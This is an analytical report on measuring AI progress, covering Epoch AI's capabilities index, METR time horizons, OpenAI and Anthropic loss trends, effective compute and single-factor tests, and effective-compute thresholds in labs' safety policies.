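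Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a speed-up in four measures. Two of them are the ECI and the time horizon from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Epoch AI built the other two measures from several mathematics benchmarks and from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and judged them mainly by how well they predicted the six months after the data they were fitted to.

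For three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit about as well, so the speed-up is clear but its size is uncertain. Epoch AI's other analysis, for example, found that growth in the time horizon sped up by only 40%, starting in October 2024.

WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't targeted. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected. The agreement among the other three measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and the ECI and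 the mathematics index share some benchmarks.

### OpenAI's loss sped up in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, analysed the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight segments with a break between them, leaving OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend show loss falling between about 4 and 10 times as fast after the break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

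Steady growth in compute wouldn't produce this pattern. Each tenfold increase removes the same percentage of the remaining reducible loss, so the loss falls by less each year. A sevenfold speed-up would have to come from much faster growth in compute, a better training recipe or a measurement error.

Growth in effective compute sped up by even more than the fall in loss did. With a starting loss of 0.90, an irreducible loss of 0.5 and the Chinchilla exponent, a fall of 0.022 multiplies implied compute by (0.400/0.378)^6.5 ≈ 1.4, and a fall of 0.156 multiplies it by (0.400/0.244)^6.5 ≈ 25. The second is almost nine times as much growth on a logarithmic scale. If the irreducible loss is 0.7 instead, the two factors are 2.1 and about 19,000. The last figure is not a credible growth rate, but it shows that a slope in loss is a poor guide to compute growth when the irreducible loss is unknown.

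Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the difference comes from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

### One company on both yardsticks

The loss trend covers only OpenAI, while the ECI record includes every developer, so part of the disagreement could come from the sample. Restricting the ECI to OpenAI's models removes that difference. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 153.3 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, or about 10 points a year. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 161.1 seven months later, or about 13 points a year. OpenAI's progress therefore sped up by about a third when measured by the ECI, compared with a factor of seven when measured by loss.

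Meta's Llama 3.1 models can again serve as a rough reference family for converting points into compute. In this release of the index, a tenfold increase in compute adds 9.7 points between the two smaller models and 5.1 points between the two larger ones. The table uses both slopes for the ECI and irreducible losses of 0.5 and 0.7 for pretraining loss.

| OpenAI's models | Yearly growth in implied compute, matched on loss | Yearly growth in implied compute, matched on ECI |
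|---|---|---|
| Before the 2026 break | 1.4 to 2.1 times | 10 to 85 times |
| After the break | 25 to 19,000 times | 24 to 430 times |

All of these figures depend on extrapolation, and the ranges in the second row are too wide to show whether the measures disagree. The measures do disagree in the first row, where the two ranges are far apart even though both describe the same company over nearly the same years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

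METR found no break in benchmark scores in 2026, either in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. It had some reason to expect one there too, since loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. In a research note of December 5, 2026, which Techkoll summarises, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest an explanation. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and both indexes let models vary how much they write, so a model that uses a long answer better can score higher with little change in loss.

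This explains the years when scores rose and loss barely moved well. It explains the lack of a break in 2026 only if gains from longer answers slowed about when gains from pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved people and computing power from work on longer answers to pretraining, but this is still only a hypothesis. Recalculating the indexes with a fixed number of output tokens would test it. If METR is right, OpenAI's scores should then show a break in early 2026.

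### Why OpenAI's loss might have fallen faster

One proposed cause is a backlog. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Around March 2026, close to METR's break, OpenAI had a new model code-named Spud, which co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could also use computing power that had become available in the meantime. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for a further scale-up in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw admits this may be wrong but considers it the default explanation, and criticises METR for omitting it.

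Between GPT-4 and the unreleased model that OpenAI included in November 2026, loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.732, or roughly 0.05 a year. If gw is right, the backlog will eventually run out and the yearly fall should drop back to roughly that average. A lasting improvement in how OpenAI does pretraining research would keep the yearly fall well above that average. Anthropic's steadier curve is slight evidence for gw's explanation, because a backlog at OpenAI would not affect Anthropic.

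Toby Ord's suspicion of a measurement artefact is harder to check, because the test text is private. The known change of tokenizer can't explain the break by itself. If the newer tokens are 3% longer on OpenAI's code, putting all the losses on the old scale would raise the earlier rate of decline to roughly 0.03 a year and lower the later one to about 0.15, making the speed-up about fivefold instead of sevenfold. The tokenizer change also came almost two years before the break. The small size of the test set has a limited effect on the trend, because every model predicts the same text and much of the sampling error cancels when the models are compared. It is a bigger problem for assuming that loss on other text fell equally fast.

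AI systems may also be speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report of November 5, 2026, that examined this at Anthropic. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI doing AI research probably explained most of the speedup.

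The public ECI shows a similar change. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Fable 5 in June 2026. The cause is much less certain. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts started in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic didn't speed up until late 2025, also about twofold. People credit AI coding agents for Anthropic's speed-up but not for OpenAI's, which came before agents were good enough. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

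The timing doesn't fit this idea well, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points above its predecessor. The idea could still hold only if the delay was in scaling up reinforcement learning rather than in starting it.

A larger model could also account for part of the increase. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's internal index and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data quite well. Spending more compute on a model could by itself produce such a jump. dprkay still expects some of the steeper slope to come from Anthropic using Mythos internally. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also accepts that AI assistance has sped up research, but attributes part of the faster progress to reinforcement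 learning making gains easier to find.

These arguments concern Anthropic's benchmark scores and don't apply well to OpenAI's loss. If AI assistance alone explained the fall in loss, OpenAI's ECI should have sped up more than it did, because AI assistants should help with post-training as well as pretraining. AI assistance may have contributed to the fall, but gw's account better fits a sharp break in one measure at one company.

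### How fast the compute for a fixed result falls

The trends above reflect both better training recipes and larger training runs. To isolate the effect of better recipes, researchers estimate how much less training compute a developer needs each year to get the same result. Epoch AI's newsletter essay on software progress collects estimates for pretraining that range from 1.1 to 300 times less compute each year. Its author guesses 10 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, for pretraining and post-training together.

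Some of this spread comes from drawing trend lines through very few models. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek-V2 scored 124.6 with about 10^24 FLOP, which implies that the compute needed fell about 14-fold a year. Sixteen months after GPT-4, Llama 3.1-70B scored 125.5 with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies only a twofold fall a year. The three scores are within two points of each other, so nearly all of the gap between the two rates comes from the choice of model. Epoch AI mentions one estimate of this kind that reached 30,000-fold a year.

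Such estimates also measure catch-up, the compute needed to repeat what another developer has already done. A later developer can use distillation to imitate a stronger model, and the estimates don't count the compute that went into that model. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. A fast catch-up rate therefore doesn't imply that the leading developer, who has no stronger model to learn from, is becoming more efficient as quickly. Distillation can't fully explain the fast rates, though, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast rates.

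Statistical models that use many systems at once are less noisy but rely on stronger assumptions. The essay's author says that one of his papers assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided many of these problems by running an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model recipe and a public training dataset, with recipes ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. They then trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because a loss comparison would depend on how closely each training set resembled the test text.

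Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold per year. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the reduction.

| Estimate | What falls | What stays fixed | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
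| Ho and colleagues | Training compute | Loss on news and Wikipedia text | 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Patel and Han | Training compute | Score on ten easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b | Training compute | Score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 2020–2025 | 2 to 5 |
| Epoch AI's overall guess | Training compute, including post-training | General capability | Recent years | 10 (2 to 50) |

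The loss-matched and task-matched figures in the first three rows are close, but they cover different periods and models, so this is little evidence that the two measures agree. Over six years, Patel and Han's rate of 1.9 compounds to 44-fold and Epoch AI's 10 to a million-fold. That gap isn't clear evidence of disagreement either, because Patel and Han left out post-training and worked at a small scale, so they would miss any gain that appears only in large models. They think better models were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, which a test at 10^19 FLOP can't measure. Their estimate for data could instead be too high at large scale, because careful filtering helps small models most.

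In Epoch AI's essay, the author has doubts about efficiency improving tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the author finds this hard to reconcile with how similar their algorithms are. Better data and gains that grow with scale could explain much of the difference, but the author isn't sure they are enough to account for it.

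### Falling prices are a different measure

Reports of falling AI costs often refer to the price of using a model rather than the compute needed to train it. Either can change without the other. A developer who halves a model's parameters and doubles its training tokens uses the same training compute, but generating each token takes about half as much computation. Prices also depend on hardware costs and profit margins.

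How fast AI prices fall depends on whether one measures the price of a given model, a given level of quality, or a completed task. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and used benchmark scores to estimate each model's quality. The price of an unchanged model fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. At constant quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell.

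*The Price of Progress* reports that prices fell 5- to 10-fold per year, much faster than Zhu found. But that study followed frontier models and used prices from before the end of 2025, while Zhu's index covers the wider market in 2025 and 2026. These differences could explain much of the gap, so the two results don't establish that price declines suddenly slowed.

Zhu also tested how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. Removing those with signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but shifted the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6. Two capability indexes can rank models almost identically and still give very different speeds of progress, because the speed depends on how far apart each index places the models.

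## Agreement between tasks as a test for a single underlying capability

Effective compute is supposed to be one number for the whole model, but each task gives a separate implied compute. If a single capability determines all the scores, one number is enough, and the implied computes should agree. Researchers can test this by comparing the implied computes across tasks.

### The argument

The argument has two premises.

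1. A model's score on each task depends only on one latent quantity θ and rises with it, so that S_i(m) = f_i(θ(m)). The function f_i can differ between tasks, but it is the same for every model.
2. In the reference family, θ rises with training compute, so that θ = r(C).

The reference curve for task i is then g_i(C) = f_i(r(C)). Reading it backwards from model m's score gives

C*_i(m) = r⁻¹(f_i⁻¹(S_i(m))) = r⁻¹(θ(m))

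Each f_i cancels, so the right-hand side no longer depends on the task. The model's implied compute must therefore be the same for every task, up to noise, however hard the tasks are and whatever units θ has.

If the implied computes differ by more than noise can explain, at least one premise is false for those models and tasks. The second premise is easy to check by seeing whether the reference family's scores all rise with compute. If they do, the first premise is false, and the new model's scores depend on something besides the quantity that drives the reference family's scores.

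Geometrically, each model is a point in a space with one axis per task, and the reference family traces a curve through this space as compute grows. If capability is a single quantity, every other model lies on the same curve, so its performance on each task implies the same compute. For a model off the curve, the implied compute depends on which task is used.

Agreement doesn't prove that capability is a single quantity. Models trained by the reference recipe differ only in compute, so they lie on the curve however their abilities are organised. A model from another recipe can also lie on the curve if its developer improved several unrelated abilities by matching amounts. Agreement on arithmetic and science questions is weak evidence about an untested task such as operating a computer. The most informative comparisons involve models with very different recipes and tasks with little in common.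 Pretraining loss can be one of the tasks, with a lower loss counting as a higher score.

### A worked example

Suppose three tasks imply log₁₀ compute of 25.0 ± 0.1, 25.1 ± 0.1 and 26.2 ± 0.15, where the second figure is the standard error. Each task gets a weight w_i = 1/s_i², where s_i is its standard error, so precise estimates count for more. The weighted mean is 25.26. The heterogeneity statistic Q, which medical researchers use to check whether several trials found the same effect, adds up the weighted squared distances from that mean:

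Q = Σ w_i (x_i − x̄)²

| Task | log₁₀ implied compute | Weight | Distance from mean | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.0 | 100 | −0.26 | 6.71 |
| B | 25.1 | 100 | −0.16 | 2.53 |
| C | 26.2 | 44.4 | +0.94 | 39.35 |

Q is about 48.6. If all three tasks had the same true value and the errors were independent and normally distributed, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of tasks). Q would then exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time and would be 48.6 or more about three times in 100 billion.

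The weighted mean corresponds to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Its standard error is only 0.06 on the log scale, but the mean does not match the estimate from any of the tasks. Tasks A and B imply 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while task C implies 1.6 × 10^26.

Without C, Q falls to 0.5, well below the threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom, so a single quantity could account for A and B. But A and B may agree only because they are similar tasks, so this result doesn't show that C is the faulty measurement.

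A statistically significant disagreement between tasks can be too small to matter. Two tasks whose estimates of effective compute differ by 12% fail the test if each estimate has a standard error of 0.01 on the log10 scale, but few uses of effective compute depend on a 12% difference. Researchers should therefore also report how much the estimates vary between tasks after allowing for noise. The usual method subtracts the value of Q expected by chance (2 in the example) from the observed Q and converts the remainder into a standard deviation between tasks. In the example, this standard deviation is 0.55 on the log10 scale, or a factor of about 3.5.

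### Errors shared through the reference curve

The calculation above treats the three errors as independent, which is rarely true when the estimates share a reference family. If researchers overestimate the training compute of every reference model by 30%, implied compute rises by 30% on every task. A training run that went slightly wrong can also lower one reference model's scores on every task and distort all the curves in the same way. These shared errors move the estimates together, so they can't explain why the estimates differ between tasks.

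To account for shared errors, replace the separate weights with a covariance matrix Σ:

Q = dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d

Here d lists each task's distance from the weighted mean, with the weights also taken from Σ. The diagonal of Σ contains the squared standard errors, and the other entries show how much error each pair of tasks shares.

Suppose two tasks imply 25.0 and 25.3, each with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are independent, Q is 2.0 and the model passes. But if a shared source contributes a standard error of 0.12 to each estimate, the independent part is only √(0.15² − 0.12²) = 0.09. Q is then 5.6, and the model fails.

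Ignoring the reference curve's error causes the opposite mistake. If few reference models did well on task C, its fitted curve may be in the wrong place, and the sampling error in the new model's score doesn't include that uncertainty. A misplaced curve would shift every new model in the same direction on C, so ten failures could be little more evidence than one.

Researchers can check for this by leaving one reference model out of the fit and running the test on it. That model should pass because it follows the reference recipe, so a failure points to a bad curve or to standard errors that are too small. They can also refit all the curves many times on random samples of the reference models to see how the errors are correlated, but this requires a larger reference family than the three Llama 3.1 models.

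### False failures and false passes

A faulty measurement on one task can make a model fail the agreement test. In the earlier example of a 198-question benchmark, memorised answers shifted implied compute by about two standard errors, and a wrong ceiling shifted it by almost three.

Training aimed at one benchmark is harder to classify. If the developer only drilled the model on the benchmark's question format, the failure is false, and the model's advantage should disappear on new questions in another format. If the advantage remains, the model has gained a real ability that the reference recipe would have needed more compute to produce. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers optimise open-weight models for benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones, so open-weight models may produce more false failures.

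A model can also pass this test because the tasks overlap. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests. Scores on three sets of knowledge questions, covering ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous subjects, correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. Agreement among those three would therefore add little to the result from any one of them.

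Wide error bars have a similar effect. If each estimate in the worked example had a standard error of 0.4, Q would be 5.5, and a 16-fold disagreement between tasks would pass the test.

For some real models, estimates of implied compute from different tasks differ by more than sampling noise seems able to explain. For Artetxe and colleagues' sparse model with 52 billion parameters, the estimates from loss on familiar text and from WinoGrande differ by 0.85 on the log scale. Sampling error in the WinoGrande scores is only about 0.25 on that scale, if the slope between the two neighbouring dense models is right. With reinforcement learning, o1's implied compute was about nine times GPT-4o's on GPQA Diamond but no higher on loss.

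### Why a dominant factor is a different result

Most published evidence for a general capability comes from principal component analysis or factor analysis. Both start from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each task. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then a second that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Factor analysis models the correlations between tasks as the result of a few latent abilities, and treats the rest of each task's variation as specific to that task.

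A large first component means that the models in the table differ mainly in one direction. Particular models can still lie far off the line. Suppose a model's log implied compute is t + d on one task and t − d on another. Across the models, the shared part t has a standard deviation of 1.5, and d has a standard deviation of 0.3. The first component then explains

1.5² / (1.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 96%

of the variance. But the two implied computes differ by 2d, which is typically 0.6, or a factor of four. If each has a standard error of 0.1, a typical model fails the agreement test by about four standard errors.

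The result also depends on which models are in the table. If the table includes only recent models of similar strength, t might have a standard deviation of 0.4. The first component would then explain 64% of the variance instead of 96%, and the correlation between the tasks would fall from 0.92 to 0.28, even though each model's two results are as far apart as before.

Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its benchmark correlations, because models released years apart rank in much the same order on almost any test. In its data, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Correlations with the ECI range from 0.46 to 0.96.

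### Principal components and equivalent compute

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports an analysis similar to the agreement test. It uses scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The first principal component of these scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was roughly a weighted average of all the scores, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third emphasised mainly programming.

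Within each family, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore described each family f by

S_m = θ_f log C_m + ν_f

Here S_m is a list of model m's component scores, θ_f shows how quickly each component rises with compute, and ν_f gives the starting point. They then asked how much compute a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match another model on a target task. If β contains the weight of each component in that task, and θ and ν belong to Llama 2, their formula simplifies to

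log C* = β·(S_m − ν) / (β·θ)

This is implied compute, which generally changes with β. It is the same for every task only if S_m lies on Llama 2's line.

For example, suppose tenfold more compute raises Llama 2's score by 1 unit on a general component and 0.5 units on a programming component. A new model matches a Llama 2 model trained with 10^24 FLOP on the general component and is 0.25 units ahead on the programming component. The new model's effective compute is then 10^24 FLOP on a task that depends only on the general component, 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP on one that depends only on programming, and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on one that weights them equally.

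In most of Ruan and colleagues' experiments, three components gave the best predictions. They predicted GPT-4's scores on two sets of agent tasks, in which a model takes actions over many steps, from the results of much weaker models. Programming ability had a large weight in both predictions. So one component explains most of the variance, but the others still help to predict particular tasks. They used equivalent compute for forecasting and didn't check whether different tasks gave the same figure.

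### How many factors?

Ilić and Gignac found the strongest evidence for a general factor. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in people.

But that factor alone didn't fit the data well. For an acceptable fit, the researchers had to add a second factor for knowledge and reading, and allow three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the two factors explained. The tests were also fairly narrow, and many came from a single benchmark, MMLU. The models came from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and many were probably fine-tuned from the same few base models. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but models with a common base should still tend to get similar scores.

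Highly correlated tasks can also differ in ways that matter for effective compute. HellaSwag and WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.95 across the 591 models, yet Artetxe's 52-billion-parameter sparse model has more than twice as much implied compute on HellaSwag as on WinoGrande. A gap in one model could be noise, but two other sizes had a similar gap.

Kearns (2026) argues in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. The thesis covers 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted. The usual statistical check suggested five factors. One of them correlated with model size and explained 72% of the variance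 that the five accounted for together.

If larger models have more of a general capability, controlling for size removes some of the variation in that capability, so a fall in the correlation isn't evidence against it. The remaining correlation of 0.48 shows that models of similar size still tend to be better or worse across many tasks.

Kearns then added model size to the analysis and converted the scores with a logistic curve. The dominant factor split into two large ones, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a smaller one explaining 14%. The split was almost the same when Kearns converted the scores but left size out. The conversion, rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have split the general factor.

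Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together, the factors explained 82% of the variance. The language modelling factor is especially relevant here because it consists mostly of tests of how well a model predicts text, measured in bits per byte. Its correlation with reasoning was only 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.53.

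The table shows how six of the models scored on each factor. An average model scores about zero.

| Model | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT text-davinci-003 | 1.21 | 0.47 | 3.58 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 0.69 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Cohere Command beta (52B) | 1.40 | −0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-NeoX | −0.33 | 1.22 | −0.30 |
| GPT-3 ada | −2.22 | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| InstructGPT text-ada-001 | −2.02 | −4.00 | −0.54 |

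If a single quantity determined all three scores, each column would rank the models in the same order, apart from noise. But GPT-NeoX is first in language modelling and fourth in both comprehension and reasoning. The two ada models have nearly the same reasoning score but very different language modelling scores.

The ada models also show why the correlation of 0.22 is weak evidence about effective compute matched on pretraining loss. Burnell and colleagues tested the InstructGPT models, not their base models, and post-training tends to worsen text prediction. The three-factor model also fitted poorly, as is common with so few language models. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, and 0.95 is usually considered good. A Bayesian analysis found much the same factors, but the reasoning factor depends heavily on two related OpenAI models that scored 3.58 and 3.11, while the next highest score was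 1.04.

The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for rating the abilities that test questions require, takes these conflicting factor counts as a sign that the analyses don't meet their preconditions. One precondition is that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. If they don't, the number of factors may mainly reflect which tests the researchers had.

### Epoch AI's second dimension

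Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a second dimension in the scores behind the ECI. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second component was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise.

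The second component gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest. This matches Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores could look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat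 stronger evidence.

The same problem limits what agreement between implied computes can show. In a contingent world, models from different companies could pass the test for years because the companies had the same priorities, then fail when one company stopped working on a skill. Epoch AI suggests using an uncontaminated benchmark for an unusual skill and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. A skill that no developer had trained for would be best, but outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on.

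None of these studies tests agreement directly by calculating one model's implied compute on several tasks and comparing the differences with their errors. Epoch AI's domain-specific indexes come fairly close. In Epoch AI's example, a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on other benchmarks.

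A general score includes most of the benchmarks used for the domain scores, so it agrees with them more closely than it would if the benchmarks were separate. Comparing mathematics directly with software engineering would avoid most of that overlap. A full test would also require estimates of the errors in both scores, including any errors they share, and a reference family of models for converting score points into compute.

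### A useful index need not be a real quantity

An average over many benchmarks can help predict how a model will do on another benchmark, even if no single capability underlies the scores. Similarly, a consumer price index helps people plan although the prices of rent, bread and phones move differently.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested this on 38 models and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used the first principal component of the other five to predict the scores of later models. They compared this predictor with three others, including Elo ratings, which come from users choosing between two models' answers.

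| Predictor | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| First principal component of the other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

The compute figures already accounted for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data. The general component still did better, presumably because it also reflects differences in training recipes.

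These results support using an index to make forecasts, but not to estimate effective compute precisely. GPQA Diamond scores rise about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, so an error of 6.8 points corresponds to a factor of 3.7 in implied compute. The error may be larger for a model that differs greatly from those used to build the index.

### No good y-axis

Critics of capability measures also object that there is no good scale for general capability. To say that progress has doubled in speed, people need a scale on which equal distances represent equal improvements, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Test scores don't provide one. A student who gets six questions out of ten right isn't 50% better at mathematics than a student who gets four.

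Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, though other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. But this spacing depends on the logistic formula used to fit the scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the formula treats improvements from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% as 10 points each. A different curve could fit about as well and space the models differently. The scores would determine the spacing if every benchmark's curve had the same shape, apart from its position and steepness, but there is little reason to expect that. Otherwise, they determine only the order of the models.

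Measures with natural units also aren't necessarily proportional to capability. Pretraining loss is a bit like human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. METR's time horizon is measured in minutes or hours, but a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable. If the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, an exponential rise in time horizon could reflect linear growth in ability.

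Effective compute avoids part of this objection. Its unit, the FLOP, has a clear meaning. The argument for agreement between tasks depends only on the order of capabilities, so stretching the scale of θ doesn't affect it. But even if every task gave the same figure for effective compute, it wouldn't follow that doubling the figure makes a model twice as capable, or that each doubling is an equal improvement.

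Thermometers once had the same problem. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agree on which of two rooms is warmer, but their degrees don't match exactly because the liquids expand unevenly. Physicists eventually used thermodynamics to define a temperature scale that didn't depend on the liquid. AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability yet, but they can often replace a question about general capability with a narrower one that has its own units, such as how many software vulnerabilities a model finds or how much a company will pay for the model's work.

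## Effective compute in safety thresholds and proposed limits

From 2023, AI companies used effective compute in their safety policies to decide when to test a new model again for dangerous abilities. The full tests take a lot of staff time, so the companies wanted a quick way to measure when a model had become notably stronger. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to disagree about which measurement should also be used to limit the models that developers may train.

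### What the policies said

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined a model's effective compute as roughly the compute its training would have needed without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Anthropic would track it through model capabilities, "e.g. cross-entropy loss on a test set", and run the full tests after every fourfold increase.

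The example doesn't fit the definition, because better fine-tuning raises effective compute as defined but leaves the base model's loss unchanged. Anthropic partly covered this gap by also requiring tests every three months. In October 2024 it kept the threshold's name and factor of four but switched to measuring performance on relevant tasks, so improvements from post-training now counted.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests after a ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough", but didn't define effective compute. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set the trigger at a sixfold increase. Both companies have since revised their policies.

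The lack of a definition of effective compute matters more than whether the trigger is a twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase. Before 2026, OpenAI's implied compute grew by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 a year when matched on loss, and by a factor of 10 to 85 a year when matched on the ECI. At those rates, a twofold trigger would have required new tests every one to two years using loss, but every two to four months using the ECI.

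### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the fourfold threshold

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. In an internal test that asks models to fix a bug or add a feature in an open-source codebase from a written description, it solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic nevertheless said the model was below the fourfold threshold, so the policy didn't require the full tests.

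The coding score alone isn't enough to determine whether that was right. On a logistic curve with a floor of zero, a rise from 38% to 64% corresponds to a 3.4-fold increase in compute if the steepness k is 2, and a 12-fold increase if k is 1. The model stays under the threshold only if k is above about 1.8.

The loss figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 fit its statement better. 机器之心 reports losses of 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the Chinchilla exponent, that fall implies a 2.1-fold increase in compute if the irreducible loss is 0.15, and a 3.3-fold increase if it is 0.20. The increase exceeds fourfold only if the irreducible loss is above about 0.21. It could be that high, but it must be below 0.225, a loss that one of Anthropic's unreleased models has already reached. Anthropic may also have used different text for its 2024 calculation.

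Loss failed more clearly as a measure with the next two versions of Sonnet, whose AECI scores rose while their loss stayed the same. A trigger based on loss would not have led to any new tests, however low the threshold.

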